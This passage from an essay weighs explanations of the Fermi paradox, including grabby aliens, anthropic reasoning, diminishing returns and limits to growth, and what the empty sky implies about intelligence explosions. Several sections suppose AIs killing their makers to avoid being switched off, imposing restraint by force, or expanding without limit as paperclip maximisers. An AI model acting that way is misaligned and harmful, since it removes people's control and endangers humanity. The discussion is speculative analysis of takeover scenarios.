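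This apparent earliness comes from a standard model of evolution in which life must pass several hard steps, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n hard steps in time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. With n = 6, the middle estimate of Hanson and colleagues, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

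Grabby civilisations would explain why we find ourselves so early, because no new civilisation can arise once they have filled the universe. Hanson and colleagues estimate that these civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. We don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light.

This reverses the argument from the observed universe, since the sky would look empty to us even though expansion was common. The theory is also consistent with a high f, because it makes civilisations at our stage very rare. If more than about one in a thousand civilisations became grabby, we should expect fewer than one other civilisation at our stage to have been active anywhere we could now see. If one in ten did, the expected number would be about 0.01.

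The theory depends heavily on the claim that we are early. If planets of small stars are mostly uninhabitable, perhaps because flares strip away their atmospheres, our date is much less unusual and there is less for a deadline to explain. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds, for instance, would escape many of these dangers. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* tested how strongly our date supports a deadline, using a simplified version of the model, and found a weak effect. Hanson and colleagues also infer how fast civilisations expand from the same silence that this speed is meant to explain. They accept that grabby civilisations might instead expand more slowly and change their surroundings so subtly that we have missed them.

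### Counting observers

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that we should treat our own existence as evidence by reasoning as though we were randomly selected from all possible observers. Under SIA, if one theory implies that a thousand times as many people are in our situation as another theory does, the first is a thousand times more likely, other things being equal.

This greatly strengthens the argument from silence. In the worked case, suppose that civilisations like ours are a thousand times as common in the universe where N is 1,000 as in the one where N is 0. SIA then cuts the prior chance that N is 0 from 50% to about 0.1%. The maximum strength of the evidence rises to about 1,000 to 1, and the empty sky makes it almost certain that f is 0. SIA likewise lowers the probability that life originates only rarely, the possibility that gave Sandberg and colleagues their 38%.

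Grace used this reasoning in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*. She compared possible worlds that differ only in where the filter lies. The same small number of planets get through it in each world. Where the filter comes late, many more planets reach our stage, so under SIA we probably live in such a world. According to *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, her summary of her thesis, other common rules for this kind of reasoning also enlarge the expected filter ahead of us. Hanson wrote that the result had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity.

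Olson and Ord gave the argument an exact form. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, q the probability that one of them goes on to expand between galaxies, and v the speed of the expansion as a fraction of light speed. The share of space that nobody has yet occupied is e<sup>−γqv³s</sup>, where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The number of civilisations that find themselves in unoccupied space is therefore proportional to:

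γ e<sup>−γqv³s</sup>

Olson and Ord assume that every order of magnitude of γ is equally plausible across a vast range. This gives each value of γ a prior weight of 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front. Adding up what remains over all values of γ gives 1/(qv<sup>3</sup>s). So SIA divides our prior probability for each value of q by q, and for each speed v by v<sup>3</sup>.

For example, if we initially thought q was equally likely to be 50% or 5%, SIA would favour 5% by ten to one. If we initially thought civilisations were equally likely to expand at 10% or 90% of light speed, SIA would make us 99.9% confident of the slower speed, because slow expansion leaves far more room for civilisations like ours.

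Suppose that astronomers survey the sky and find no expanding civilisations. If the survey would have detected 30% of the visible ones, the probability of the slow speed falls from 99.9% to 73%, because slow expanders should have been easy to see. A perfect survey brings it back to 50%. But neither survey changes the estimate of q. If γ can take almost any value, a null survey is evidence that civilisations like ours are rarer than SIA had suggested, but it doesn't change the chance that each of them expands. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* reports a related result, that SIA favours roughly the largest number of civilisations that doesn't make an empty sky too unlikely.

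On Olson and Ord's assumptions, SIA lowers our estimate of q because we live in unoccupied space, and further surveys that find nothing don't lower it more. They point out that q combines the chance of surviving with the chance of then expanding, and that SIA lowers our estimates of both. They find this troubling for humanity's prospects, although q could also be low for a harmless reason, such as a decision not to expand.

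In the model, expansion counts whether people or their machines carry it out, so an AI that killed us and then filled the universe would raise q. A low q therefore isn't specifically a warning about AI. Grace similarly concluded in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that SIA and the Great Filter make it less likely both that we will settle space peacefully and that an unfriendly AI explosion will settle it in our place.

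### Should we accept these conclusions?

If two theories of physics fit every experiment so far equally well but one implies a trillion times as many observers like us, SIA favours that one by a trillion to one. Many people find this absurd, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated it with a "presumptuous philosopher" who tells physicists not to bother testing the theories. But anyone who uses SIA to dismiss the possibility that life hardly ever begins is relying on the same reasoning.

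*SIA won't doom you*, whose author at first accepted Grace's argument, objects that the argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and civilisations may later pass a filter that none has passed yet. If civilisations like ours were common now but had been rare until recently, the sky would be empty even with no barrier ahead of us. Olson and Ord's model partly meets this objection, because it includes a history of planet formation, and the constant s that reflects this history drops out of their result. They still assume that intelligent life appears a few billion years after its planet forms, so many civilisations could have come before us if life is common.

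Their result for q also depends on the very broad prior for γ. If biologists established how often civilisations arise, we could no longer account for a null survey by revising γ, and an empty sky would again be direct evidence against a high q.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* rejects the pessimistic conclusion on the grounds that we may be simulated. If advanced civilisations can simulate people like us in enormous numbers, SIA makes it most likely that we are in a simulation. The stars we see might then be part of it and provide little evidence about any real filter. This objection would also remove the evidence against visible expansion, since the empty sky would no longer be a view of the real universe.

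Rejecting SIA doesn't lead to an agreed alternative. The Self-Sampling Assumption says to reason as though we were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in some group. The answer can depend on which group we choose, and observing the sky can't settle that choice. If the group includes AIs, an explosion that created trillions of them would make it very surprising to find ourselves among the few early humans, so we should doubt that one is coming. If the group includes only humans, an explosion that ended humanity would keep the total number of humans small and make our place among them typical, so we should expect one. Grace noted this reversal in *SIA says AI is no big threat*.

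## Could diminishing returns themselves explain the empty sky?

Advanced minds might be common but have little reason to expand to other stars, because each additional unit of matter or energy would benefit them less. This explanation relies on diminishing returns to resources, whereas the debate about a rapid intelligence explosion concerns diminishing returns to research, which slow the growth of intelligence.

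An AI could face diminishing returns to research without facing diminishing returns to resources, or the reverse. One that became superintelligent in a week might have little use for more than a few power stations. Another might need ten thousand years to reach the same level but still have a use for every star within reach, and that delay would be too short for astronomers to notice. Diminishing returns to research could explain an empty sky only if they stopped nearly every civilisation from developing interstellar travel.

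### Vallstrom's argument from cooperation and wealth

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) starts from the theory that morality evolved as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The same pressure to cooperate acts on AIs if they vary, copy themselves and differ in how well they survive. Vallstrom argues that cooperation becomes more advantageous as material safety and wealth increase. Vallstrom also thinks old societies may give way to super-AIs, which are probably feasible and would be fitter than their makers.

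Wealth might favour cooperation if each extra unit of resources brings less benefit than the last. In a simple example, two societies have 100 units each and an even chance of winning a war that would leave the winner with 200 units and the loser with 1. If benefit is proportional to resources, war is worth 100.5 on average and peace 100, so the two are nearly equal. If benefit is the logarithm of resources (to base ten), war is worth about 1.15 on average and peace 2, because doubling its resources would help a society much less than losing almost all of them would hurt it.

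Vallstrom infers from the same diminishing returns that there may be no incentive, on the whole, to colonise entire galaxies. In the latest version of his paper, he counts returns as diminishing only if benefit grows more slowly than any root of the resources. If benefit grew with the square root, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would still be worth about 316,000 times as much as one star. He proposes that benefit grows logarithmically instead.

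Even if benefits grow only with the logarithm of power, expanding to other stars would still be worthwhile. If each tenfold increase in power brings one unit of benefit, going from humanity's present energy use to the whole output of the Sun would bring about 13 units, and going from the Sun to the whole galaxy would bring another 11. The second star alone would bring 0.3 units, far more than the 0.0000000004 or so lost if sending machines there permanently used up a billionth of the first star's output.

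This calculation assumes that a civilisation can use a distant star's energy as easily as its own, which is doubtful. Freitas (1984), in *Fermi's Paradox*, argued that colonists would become independent competitors for the same limited resources. A question and its answer could take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, long enough for the colonists to evolve into something else, and he questioned what the senders would gain. These problems seem a better reason for a civilisation to stay at home than logarithmic returns.

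Vallstrom's argument about cooperation does little to explain the empty sky. It gives a society a reason not to attack its neighbours, but an uninhabited star has no owner to attack. His evolutionary premise may even count against him. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, however little each new star benefits those who settle it. If some AIs keep spreading while others are content with what they have, those that spread will become the most numerous. Vallstrom points out that colonisation can't be exponential, since every entity takes up space, but he also calculates that one society could settle the galaxy in about 500,000 years, a twenty-thousandth of the galaxy's age.

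### Danger, collapse and burnout

Danger could also be a reason for restraint, even if more resources would be very useful. In the 1983 paper that called Tipler's reasoning solipsistic, Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that unconstrained self-replicating probes could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev says they argued that advanced civilisations may therefore avoid building such probes. Ivliev replies that this argument rules out only uncontrolled copying, since a prudent civilisation could still send probes that make a few copies each, or none.

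Vallstrom doubts that unsustainable growth explains the silence, but Haqq-Misra and Baum think it could in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). A society whose consumption grows faster than its supply of resources must eventually slow down or collapse. They cite Easter Island as a probable case of collapse, though researchers now dispute that account. They also cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as an intelligent people who don't expand exponentially. Civilisations elsewhere might have grown too slowly to reach us, or might have filled the galaxy and then collapsed without leaving traces that we have found. On this view, the silence rules out only civilisations that expand quickly and last.

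However, expansion would have to be very slow to explain the empty sky. A civilisation that took 100 million years to double its number of stars would still grow from one star to 100 billion in less than four billion years. The collapse of a galaxy-wide civilisation is also hard to explain, because colonies light years apart would have to fail separately. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that sustainability can't resolve the paradox if it stops only some civilisations before they set out. The argument relies on a limit to how much anyone can transport between stars. Colonies that exchange almost nothing can't use up one another's resources, so one colony's failure need not spread to the rest.

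Wong and Bartlett's *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022) starts from increasing returns. Larger cities produce more wealth and patents per person, but they also use more energy per person. In a growth equation taken from research on cities, the growth rate of a population of N people is roughly proportional to N<sup>b</sup>, where b is about 1.2. If b is above 1, the population and its demand for resources become infinite at a finite date in this equation. A major innovation can reset the process, but the time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/N<sup>b−1</sup>. If b is 1.2, this interval halves each time the population grows 32-fold.

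Wong and Bartlett suppose that the internet could make a whole planet behave like one such city. Eventually an innovation would come too late and the civilisation would burn out, unless it had already recognised the danger and chosen stability over growth, which they call a homeostatic awakening. Neither outcome leads to expansion across the galaxy. They add that interactions between AIs might raise b, and that if b exceeded 2, the intervals between crises would add up to a finite time, so the civilisation could not last beyond a certain date.

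That threshold of 2 is correct if the population grows by the same number of people between each crisis and the next. But if the population doubles each time, the intervals have a finite sum for any b above 1, just as Ord's shrinking generation times do. At b = 1.2, they add up to about 7.7 times the first interval. If Wong and Bartlett's equation applies to civilisations at all, burnout could therefore happen at lower values of b than they suggest.

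Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, doubt that diminishing returns explain the empty sky. Wong and Bartlett use Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as examples of collapse, but Jackson and Criado-Perez consider these local failures, after which other societies absorbed much of what was lost. Countries can also learn from one another's crises, as they did from the Chernobyl disaster. The pattern isn't universal even among cities, since crime in India rises less than proportionally with a city's population. Jackson and Criado-Perez conclude that some civilisations, though not all, could probably keep growing.

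Burnout might not be permanent either. Wong and Bartlett expect that survivors, or another species, could build a new civilisation and repeat the cycle. If each cycle took 100,000 years, a planet could go through ten thousand of them in a billion years. If each civilisation had a one in a thousand chance of avoiding burnout, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

### One exception is enough

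Each of these explanations has to apply to nearly every civilisation, because a single civilisation that kept expanding could fill the galaxy. Freitas quotes Dyson's description of such a civilisation as "a cancer of purposeless technological exploitation." Freitas answers that our observations exclude only rapacious civilisations, and guesses that 99% of possible types are not rapacious. He adds that the rapacious ones might destroy themselves before their work became visible.

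Diminishing returns are a good explanation for the empty sky if few civilisations came before us. But even if only 1% of civilisations are rapacious and 99% of those destroy themselves, a million civilisations would almost certainly include a rapacious one that survived and that we could see.

Diminishing returns to resources are least likely to restrain an AI whose goal has no upper bound. A paperclip maximiser can make as many paperclips from its billionth star as from its first, if the stars and their planets are alike. People may lose interest in more wealth, but we can infer little from that about an AI whose designers specified its goal badly. Even a modest goal can justify expansion, since an AI that wanted only to keep one object safe could always use more resources to guard it.

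### Quiet expansion

Ivliev argues that not all civilisations would refrain from expanding, and that expansion need not be conspicuous. He was responding to a May 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov, who thinks civilisations will leave their most complex decisions to AIs. Popov argues that if people want to settle the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, rational AIs may see no point in it. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks rational AIs would still want backups in other star systems, since one disaster could destroy everything in a single system.

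He expresses this as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let p be the chance of such a disaster per billion years, V the value a civilisation places on its survival, and c the share of its energy that a backup programme would use. The programme is rational if:

pV > c

Ivliev thinks c would be tiny. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. The kinetic energy needed each year is less than a ten-millionth of the energy humanity now uses in a year.

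The inequality leaves out the danger that worried Sagan and Newman. Let q be the chance per billion years that the probes themselves cause a disaster, for example because a distant copy changes and returns as a rival. The condition is then pV > c + qV. If c is negligible, V no longer matters, and the programme is rational only if p is greater than q. A cautious civilisation might well decide that p is not greater. But Ivliev's argument requires only that a few civilisations decide otherwise, because one old civilisation could seed a large region over millions of years.

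Such an expansion could be very hard to see. Freitas calculated that self-replicating probes making ten copies each for eleven generations could visit every star in the galaxy using about as much material as Ceres, the largest asteroid. Ivliev expects small machines that stay dormant for long periods, emit little heat and leave living planets alone.

However, he doesn't think this quietness explains the empty sky. If old civilisations with self-sustaining, AI-run industries in space had been common, we should expect at least a few probes nearby. Since nobody has found any, he infers that such civilisations probably never arose close enough to reach us. He puts the Great Filter before that stage, which he guesses humanity could reach in 50 to 200 years.

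The lack of known probes is weak evidence for this. Freitas estimated in 1984 that at least 99.9999% of the solar system's orbital space had not been searched for objects one to ten metres across. Astronomers have better instruments now, but Ivliev himself calls searches for alien artefacts underdeveloped. Quiet expansion also creates more chances for an exception, because any one of a billion probes could lose its limits. A shutdown command would take a thousand years to reach a probe a thousand light years away.

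### Who would enforce restraint?

Universal restraint might be possible if something enforced it. A civilisation contains many groups with different aims, and all of them would have to refrain from expanding for millions of years. Voluntary agreement is unlikely to last that long, but a dominant AI with stable preferences could impose it. The AI might persuade everyone, kill everyone or prevent launches by force. Preventing launches by force looks the most plausible, because persuasion would have to work on every later generation, and an AI that killed everyone would still have to restrain itself.

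Some people have concluded from this that the empty sky is evidence against a long future in which AI leaves people free to pursue their own ambitions. On this view, the realistic aim is to make domination by AI as humane as possible.

We need an enforcer to explain the empty sky only if many civilisations came before us, and there may have been none. Even then, the explanation relies on a coincidence, because nearly every dominant AI would have to prefer restraint. One that preferred growth could expand without opposition at home. A single enforcer for the whole galaxy would be a better explanation. The first civilisation might have spread quietly and stopped all later ones from expanding visibly, so that only its choice mattered. But it would need machines close enough to every inhabited planet, including ours, to intervene, and we have no evidence of them.

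### Destruction without expansion

Garrett's proposal that AI is the Great Filter explains the silence without assuming that civilisations restrain themselves. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Garrett assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and develop AI, then superintelligence, early in their history. According to Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), he suggests that AI destroys almost all of them before they settle a second planet, so they can communicate for only 100 to 200 years.

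Garrett accepts that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence for a filter. But by Grace's argument, his proposal works only if the AI destroys its makers and then fails to expand, because it either doesn't survive or doesn't want to.

Diminishing returns to resources could explain why an AI wouldn't want to expand, but they make it harder to explain why it would kill people. An AI with little use for more resources has little reason to kill people for theirs. It might still kill them to avoid being switched off and then stay where it was, but almost every such AI would have to do this to explain the empty sky. Vallstrom's super-AIs stay at home and cooperate, which avoids this difficulty but means they don't act as Garrett's filter.

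It is easier to imagine a disaster that destroys both the makers and the AI. Centauri Dreams mentions AI weapons whose use escalates to nuclear war. If the AIs still depended on human industry, they would fail with it. But such a disaster wouldn't require superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, so it would be little evidence about whether either is possible.

### Limited appetite or slow progress?

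If advanced AIs have little use for more resources, intelligence explosions could have happened many times without leaving anything for astronomers to find. Vallstrom's explanation assumes that super-AIs are feasible, and it works equally well whether they took a week or ten thousand years to develop. It therefore supports the claim that advanced AIs would seek limited resources, but not the claim that their intelligence would grow slowly. It also weakens the astronomical argument against foom, because that argument assumes the machines would consume star systems.

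Diminishing returns to research may even give an AI a stronger reason to expand, if it wants to keep making progress. Vallstrom proposes logarithmic returns to research too. Suppose each further step in an AI's research takes ten times as much energy as the last, and the AI starts with as much as humanity uses now. It could take about 13 steps before it needed the Sun's entire output, and the next would require ten stars. A sceptic who expects research to become much harder therefore can't assume that advanced AIs will lose interest in expanding, unless the AIs also lose interest in further progress.

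Even an AI that wanted only limited resources might want far more than humanity uses. On the logarithmic scale described above, an AI that started from humanity's energy use would get more than half the benefit of the whole galaxy's energy from the Sun alone. It might have no use for other stars but still take the Earth apart to build solar collectors around the Sun.

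## What range of futures for intelligent life remains plausible?

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the possibilities into four families. Humanity may die out. Civilisation may repeatedly collapse and recover. It may settle on a permanent plateau at today's level or somewhat above it. Or it may reach what Bostrom calls a posthuman condition, a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life, for example because people live for many centuries or exist as software.

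Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse and a plateau become less likely the further ahead we look. For collapse to recur indefinitely, its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilisation without ever killing everyone. A plateau would require every route to posthumanity to stay closed. Physics seems to allow at least some of these routes, and if the only difficulty is that they take many feasible steps, posthumanity would be delayed but not prevented. People could decide to stop, but the decision would have to hold everywhere for tens of thousands of years. If the chance of leaving the human range, upwards or downwards, were 1% per century, the probability that humanity would still be in it would be 37% after 10,000 years and 0.004% after 100,000 years. A very stable political system with powerful surveillance might keep the chance of leaving much lower, which is why Bostrom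 thinks a plateau is more likely to last than recurrent collapse.

Bostrom also collects estimates of the risk of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie gave a 30% chance that humanity won't survive the next five centuries, and Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He warns that people who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it.

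An intelligence explosion, whether fast or slow, could lead to posthumanity or to extinction. Bostrom draws a steep path and a gradual path to posthumanity. On a scale of centuries, an explosion that took five years would look almost as steep as one that took a week. If AIs drove humanity extinct and then settled the galaxy, alien astronomers might not be able to tell the result from posthumanity.

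Progress wouldn't necessarily plateau if an intelligence explosion failed to happen. Bostrom accepts that feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. Even without one, biotechnology might change human life, and so might uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running it on a computer. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, and each copy would have all the original's skills. With enough hardware to run the copies, the supply of skilled labour could explode without anyone designing a more intelligent mind.

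### Must something stop us soon?

The lack of visible alien civilisations might seem to favour a plateau or a collapse. In the LessWrong post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, Shmi (2026) argues that if we are typical, something will stop our growth fairly soon. The post sets the rule of thumb that straight lines on graphs often continue, which it associates with the blogger Scott Alexander, against the Copernican assumption that humanity isn't special.

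Shmi thinks the rule that trends continue conflicts with the rule that we are typical. If the growth trend continues, an AI that takes the Earth from us will keep growing until it visibly changes a planet or a star. If we are typical, this has already happened in countless other places, and we should see stars suddenly brighten, dim or disappear, but we don't. So either we are unique, or growth slows before it becomes visible.

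Shmi measures growth by energy use, which has risen by about seven orders of magnitude over human history. Another three would make us a Type I civilisation on Kardashev's scale, which uses energy on the scale of a whole planet, and thirteen would make us Type II, which uses the whole output of its star. Growth should become visible somewhere in that range. Shmi concludes that, unless we are unique, something will limit growth within the next five to seven orders of magnitude. The post gives no calculation for "five to seven", which is a guess from the lower half of the range. Shmi doesn't know what the limit would be and allows that it could be self-destruction, but thinks it would differ from the usual story of an AI that consumes without limit.

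Even if civilisations are common, astronomers' surveys imply only that growth in their power use usually stops within about twelve orders of magnitude of humanity's current level. The Hephaistos search looked for swarms of collectors that capture at least a tenth of their star's light, which for a star like the Sun is about twelve orders of magnitude more power than humanity uses now. A civilisation that stopped after seven orders of magnitude would use one two-millionth of its star's output, and nobody could detect it, so the surveys don't support a limit that low.

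Shmi told commenters that an AI could destroy humanity and remain invisible from far away only if it stopped growing within a narrow window. But on the scale Shmi uses, that window is wider than all of humanity's growth so far.

Several commenters disputed the premise that we are typical. One asked why the lack of visible AIs should count against an AI catastrophe when the lack of visible civilisations doesn't count against their existence. The same commenter then used Shmi's premise to argue for the opposite conclusion, that some of the civilisations around at least 10<sup>22</sup> stars must have wanted to expand, and since none reached us, something destroys civilisations, quite possibly AI. The commenter considered both arguments unsound, because what we see is better evidence that other star systems are unlike ours, and thought Shmi's argument deserved no weight.

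Shmi replied that if we alone have passed the Great Filter, we have to explain why we are so unusual. This is less puzzling than it seems, because however rare civilisations are, only planets that have one contain anybody to ask the question. There is also a substantial chance that nobody came before us. The strongest version of Shmi's argument is that if many civilisations came before us, something usually stops them before they enclose their stars.

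Another commenter doubted that we can predict what a superintelligence would do with a star, and suggested that people who expect Dyson spheres may be like squirrels who expect a superintelligence to hoard an astronomical quantity of nuts. Shmi agreed that this was quite possible. Shmi had also argued that "grabby" aliens anywhere in the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours, would almost certainly have reached us already. But Hanson and colleagues would also expect no such aliens that close, since they estimate that we won't meet any for at least 200 million years.

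### Growth like today's can't last

We certainly don't live at a typical time. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, points out that if the world economy grows by 2% a year, it will double every 35 years and be 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky infers that our century will probably rank among the eighty or so fastest-growing of all time.

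In *Limits to growth* (2009), Robin Hanson argued that present growth can't continue for another ten thousand years. He assumed that the economy doubles every fifteen years, which would multiply it by 10<sup>200</sup> over those ten thousand years. Even if we could use all the matter within a million light years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10<sup>140</sup> people at today's standard of living.

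The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009) that value need not depend on matter. He imagined a universe with one person and a virtual reality machine that makes whatever the person thinks happen. If the person regards this as a good substitute for reality, Caplan saw no reason to deny that the person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

Karnofsky answers a similar objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021). Suppose the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and imagine a year made up entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person living such a year, the total would be about 3 × 10<sup>77</sup> times today's economy. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those years to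 become about 20 billion times better.

He doesn't claim to have proved that such growth is impossible. In a discussion of *This Can't Go On* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he agreed that the atom comparison is an intuition pump and not an airtight argument. One participant suggested using the Bekenstein bound instead, which caps how much information a region with a given size and energy can hold. Another calculated that the Earth could hold about 10<sup>75</sup> bits. If today's economy used one bit and increased its use by 2% a year, it would reach that limit in about 8,700 years. A far more generous limit therefore makes little difference to the date, although nobody knows how much value a bit can carry.

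All these calculations limit how long growth can last, not how fast it can be. If the economy can grow by a factor G in total and doubles every D years, growth can last for:

T = D × log<sub>2</sub> G

For G = 10<sup>70</sup>, that is about 233 doublings.

| Doubling time | How long growth could last |
|---|---|
| 35 years | 8,100 years |
| 15 years | 3,500 years |
| 1 year | 233 years |
| 1 month | 19 years |
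| 15 days | Less than 10 years |

Faster growth uses up the same 233 doublings sooner. The shorter time estimates are somewhat too long, because nobody could cross the galaxy in 233 years to use all its atoms. The solar system has about 10<sup>57</sup> atoms, enough for 189 doublings, and the few thousand stars within 150 light years would add only about a dozen more. But 189 doublings are far more than an intelligence explosion needs, so an argument that growth can't be fast has to be based on some other limit, such as the generation time or the heat given off by factories.

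Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possible futures. He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely, since growth has sped up over the long run, and he cites an extrapolation by David Roodman in which output becomes infinite this century. That curve is a poor forecast because the data on ancient populations are weak, but the atom comparison doesn't depend on historical data.

### Vinding's case for near-zero growth

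In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) uses the same limits to argue that growth rates will fall almost to zero soon, on a cosmic timescale. He also cites limits on computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if computers kept doubling in power every two years, they would reach the physical limit for a one-kilogram machine in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light couldn't keep up such doubling for more than 600 years.

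Vinding also suspects that growth may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3% when he wrote, although it had doubled three times in between. For most of economic history, three doublings had brought faster growth. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), he adds that most economists don't expect an explosion, that Moore's Law is ending and that the growth of supercomputers has been slowing for years. He accepts that futures with rapid growth may deserve more attention, but points out that this wouldn't make them more probable.

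The slowdown since the 1960s is evidence against a rapid intelligence explosion, but it is partly due to slower population growth, which may not limit AI. World population growth has fallen from about 2% a year to less than 1%, so the number of potential workers and researchers has been rising more slowly. AI systems that do research could make that number rise faster again. Companies have also kept buying many more chips, even though individual chips are improving more slowly.

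The researcher Caspar Oesterheld reminded Vinding that confident predictions of limits to growth had failed before. Vinding replied that those predictions relied on questionable assumptions about food and natural resources, whereas his rely on well-established physics. He also considered the possibility that value depends on the arrangements of matter, which are far more numerous than atoms. He answered that people pay for the actual state of things, not for the number of states they could be in, and that arranging or transmitting anything takes energy.

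These are good replies about the long-run outcome, but Vinding leaves open how we get there. He says growth could first rise well above the rates of the 1960s, and he discusses Hanson's proposal that the economy might double every week or two in the next economic era. If that happened within seventy years, the economy would reach its limits within a century or two. Near-zero growth in the year 3000 is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion in this century.

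### Five outcomes of a self-improvement loop

The next table sorts the outcomes by how far a loop of AI improving AI gets, whereas Bostrom's families describe what happens to people. "Visible" means visible to surveys like those astronomers have done so far.

| Outcome | Returns to research it needs | Sky it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop fizzles | r below 1, or a severe compute bottleneck | Empty, unless civilisations expand without an explosion | Ideas get harder to find in nearly every field | Most central estimates of r are above 1, and computing power is still growing |
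| It accelerates and stops within a few orders of magnitude | r above 1 at first, then falling returns or a low ceiling | Empty, with the same exception | Generation times have a minimum, and AIs learn best where a computer can check the answers | Nobody has found a natural limit near the human level |
| It reaches planetary scale and stops | Good enough to automate most industry, at any speed | Empty | The Earth can't get rid of much more heat, and AIs might destroy themselves or restrain one another | Space offers far more energy, and one exception could fill a galaxy |
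| It expands quietly | Good enough to build self-copying probes, at any speed | No captured stars, but perhaps small probes near us | Probes need little energy, and most of the solar system is unsearched | Nobody has found a probe, and every copy would have to stay restrained |
| It expands visibly | Good enough to build self-copying industry in space, at any speed | Captured stars or galaxies, if earlier civilisations did the same | Physics seems to allow it, and billions of years are available | Surveys have found none, which matters only if there were earlier civilisations |

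Estimates of r help to distinguish a loop that fizzles from one that accelerates. They are much less useful for predicting whether a civilisation will reach planetary industry or expansion, because it could also do so through centuries of ordinary research. Astronomical surveys can provide evidence against visible expansion, but they cannot distinguish among the other four outcomes.

The table also has no row for extinction, because people could die out in several of these outcomes. An AI could kill everyone and then stall, or do so while expanding into space. Expansion doesn't require extinction, since people might direct it or live comfortably alongside it.

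### How much growth would be dangerous?

An intelligence explosion can stop far short of using a star's full energy output and still change or end human life. The most dangerous steps may need no growth in energy use. Bostrom's examples include an engineered virus that spreads as easily as influenza and is as deadly as HIV. Designing one takes knowledge, and a laboratory uses very little power.

More intelligence needn't take much power either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so all eight billion together use less than 1% of humanity's energy. If computers were as efficient as brains, our present energy supply could run a trillion minds, more than a hundred for every living person. Today's AIs may be much less efficient, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's existing chips could already run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

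The benefits could be just as large without growth that astronomers would notice. Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. Medicine that achieved this would transform society even if AI research stopped the next day.

If energy use on Earth grew, it would become dangerous long before a distant astronomer could detect it. A hundredfold increase from sources such as fusion would heat the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, waste heat would bring the Earth to boiling point after an increase of a little more than four orders of magnitude. Shmi's limit of five to seven orders of magnitude would therefore not protect against an AI that kept its industry on this planet. The astronomer would still need to see roughly a hundred million times more power to notice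 anything.

A limit far above human intelligence also leaves open who will be in charge when growth reaches it. One of Shmi's commenters argued that even if something eventually stops everything that comes from Earth, people would be better off alive and in control until then than turned into paperclips.
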